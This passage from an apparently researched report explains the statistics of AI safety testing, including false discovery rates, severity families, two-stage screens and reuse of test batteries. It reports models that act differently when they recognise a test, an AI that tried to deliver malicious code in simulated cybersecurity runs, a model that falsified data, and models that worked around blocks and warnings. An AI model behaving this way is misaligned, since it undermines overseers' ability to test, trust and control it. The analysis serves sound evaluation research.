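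In *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007), Efron describes a prostate cancer study in which 28 genes passed a cutoff that about 2.7 null genes would pass by chance, for an estimated FDR of about 10%. He notes that each of the 28 has a 10% chance of being false only if the genes are exchangeable. Serious and trivial behaviours in a language model are not exchangeable if the trivial ones are much more likely to be real.

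Padding can also hide real failures. If a developer adds 1,800 behaviours that the model certainly lacks, the threshold for the top rank falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005. Benjamini-Hochberg would then flag only one of the five behaviours it flagged in the earlier table.

A tester can respond by weighting the errors. If a serious flag counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the weighted false share of the list with 90 trivial entries is 100/190, or 53%, and the list fails. Alternatively, the tester can divide each p-value by a weight chosen beforehand, with the weights averaging 1, and then run Benjamini-Hochberg as usual. With a weight of 5, a p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.0004, low enough for a serious behaviour to pass on its own. This helps find serious failures, but it also lets through more false serious flags, so it does not solve the problem of the 10 false entries.

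The simplest remedy is to treat the serious behaviours as a separate family with its own FDR. For 110 serious behaviours, the top-rank threshold is about 0.0009, regardless of how many trivial failures the model has. If none of the 110 is present, the chance of any false serious flag is at most 10%. Each additional family adds another chance of producing a list of false flags, so two or three families are better than twenty.

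All these remedies require a severity scale that the tester fixes before seeing the results. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

### A lenient screen, then a stricter test

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for tolerating more false alarms in studies of whether AI helps people to cause serious harm, because missing a danger is worse. It warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can cause studies to miss real risks. It recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, and designing studies with at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety.

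A lenient screen is acceptable if a second test on fresh data follows it. In the battery of 200 behaviours, the uncorrected test flags about 8 of the 10 real failures and 9 or 10 absent behaviours. Suppose the tester runs each of these 18 or so behaviours another 240 times, counts only the new runs, and applies Bonferroni's correction for 18 tests. A behaviour now needs 23 violations to be flagged. About 93% of the remaining real failures and 0.2% of the absent behaviours reach that threshold, so the final list contains 7 or 8 real failures and hardly ever a false one.

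The second stage adds about 4,200 runs to the original 16,000. If the tester had instead spread all 20,200 runs evenly over the 200 behaviours and used Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% target, the screen would have found only about 5 of the real failures.

Rereading flagged transcripts removes false alarms, but it isn't a test on fresh data and can't show how often a confirmed behaviour recurs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review in AISI's study of whether models sabotage safety research. A judge flagged a small share of the transcripts, people reviewed a subset of these, and every transcript they reviewed was a false positive.

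Strict control is most justified when people act on a flag before anyone can confirm it. For example, OpenAI's internal monitor can page staff who are able to stop a running job. If such a monitor checked a million harmless transcripts a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would send 1,000 needless pages a day, and staff would probably start to ignore them. A published accusation is also hard to take back, and a developer may damage a model by retraining it to remove a behaviour it never had.

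The relative harm of misses and false alarms in Kaur's analysis also gives a rule for individual flags. If a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + L). This threshold is about 1% when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 91% when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. No single FDR target suits both situations. For a battery that a developer runs before release, with time to repeat tests, a lenient first stage seems clearly better.

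### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tissue sample, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them. The p-value for that 1% can be valid and still provide little evidence about how the model behaves in use.

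AISI's study placed models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety work. A model can recognise such a scenario as a test because its surroundings look artificial or because the task is unusual. Souly and colleagues largely fixed the first problem by imitating a real coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real sessions did, partly because the stakes were so high. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

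In April 2026, AISI reported in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that it found no spontaneous sabotage by four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate would be 1%, but the scenarios share many elements and so are not fully independent. When asked, all four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so the bound applies to situations that the models can recognise as tests.

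Models' awareness that they may be in a test also complicates comparisons between versions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight models behaved in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. A permutation test would correctly show that the models behaved differently, but not whether this was because the later models were better aligned or because they more often suspected a test.

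Testing can also overstate a failure rate, because a model that believes its targets are fake may be more willing to attack them. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its rate against real targets might be lower.

It is unclear how often awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but also cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though its detailed evidence on behaviour comes from one model. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer severity-3 flags than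 its predecessor. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, so the awareness that models expressed does not explain the reduction.

Excluding runs in which the model mentions that it is being tested, as one would if it had seen the test in training, is a sensible check but may not go far enough. Suppose the model that recognises 90% of tests mentions this in only 40% of all runs. Excluding those runs raises its observed violation rate from 1% to 1.7%, still far below its 10% rate in situations it believes are real.

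Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions from their tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo believes that such low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model was aware of being evaluated.

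### The same questions in another format

A model's score can change with the format of the questions, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* gave five models the same questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, in two formats. 83% of the responses were safe when the questions were multiple-choice, compared with 99.2% when they were open-ended. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 percentage points to less than 2.5.

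If the tolerance for biased answers were 10%, these models would, on average, clearly fail in one format and pass in the other. Asking more questions would only make both results more certain. Neither result is a false discovery in the statistical sense, because each is correct for the format tested.

The grader might have been more lenient with open-ended answers. To check, the researcher compared the formats on two sets of factual questions. Open-ended answers scored 9.2 points lower on one set and 1.0 lower on the other, so general leniency is unlikely, though the grader could still be lenient about bias in particular. The researcher first noticed the effect by accident, then tested it in a separate experiment with 18 checks specified in advance, of which 15 passed fully and 3 partly. This is a good way to confirm an exploratory finding. Many tests for scheming already use open-ended scenarios,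 so this gap may not apply to them.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the violation rate for the other without an assumption that links the two.

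### Using the same battery again

False flags accumulate as developers run the same battery on one release after another. If a developer controls the FDR at 10% for each release, and none of the models has any of the behaviours, each release has up to a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Twelve releases together have up to a 72% chance.

Online FDR control limits the false share of the whole record as tests arrive one by one. In a simple version, the tester divides a budget among all present and future tests by choosing shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1. Test number j flags a behaviour if its p-value is at most

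α × γⱼ × (D + 1),

where α is the target FDR and D is the number of flags so far. If test j makes a false flag, the record contains at least D + 1 flags, so this one adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. The probability of a false flag is at most α × γⱼ × (D + 1). Multiplying the two gives α × γⱼ, and these contributions add up to at most α. The argument requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier results were.

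Padding the results with trivial findings also affects the online version. With 12 releases, 200 behaviours and equal shares, the threshold starts at 0.1/2,400, or about 0.00004. Each flag raises it by that same amount, so ten trivial findings would make it eleven times as high for a serious behaviour tested later.

A bigger problem is that developers use the results to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true violation rate of 12.5% for some behaviour. The earlier test, with 80 runs and a tolerance of 5%, has an 80% chance of flagging each version, so the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. If the developer releases a version the test missed and reports the same results as evidence of safety, those results will not show the failure. Online FDR control cannot prevent this because it limits false flags, not missed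 failures.

Fresh runs of the chosen version would flag the behaviour 80% of the time. But if the developer has also trained on the scenarios, the model may have learned to behave well only in those, so testers also need held-out scenarios that the developer does not use for training or selection. OpenAI built several of its tests for Astra after training had finished. In one, Astra never tried to get round a block after a second model blocked an action, while its predecessor tried to in 5% of runs. In another, Astra worked around warnings in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests does not show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

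Held-out scenarios become less useful each time a developer sees the results and changes the model in response, because the next version has partly adapted to them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep the scenarios under controlled access, which slows this adaptation but does not help if the model can recognise any test written in a similar style. Held-out scenarios also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to include. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for risks defined in advance, and two test for unforeseen failures.
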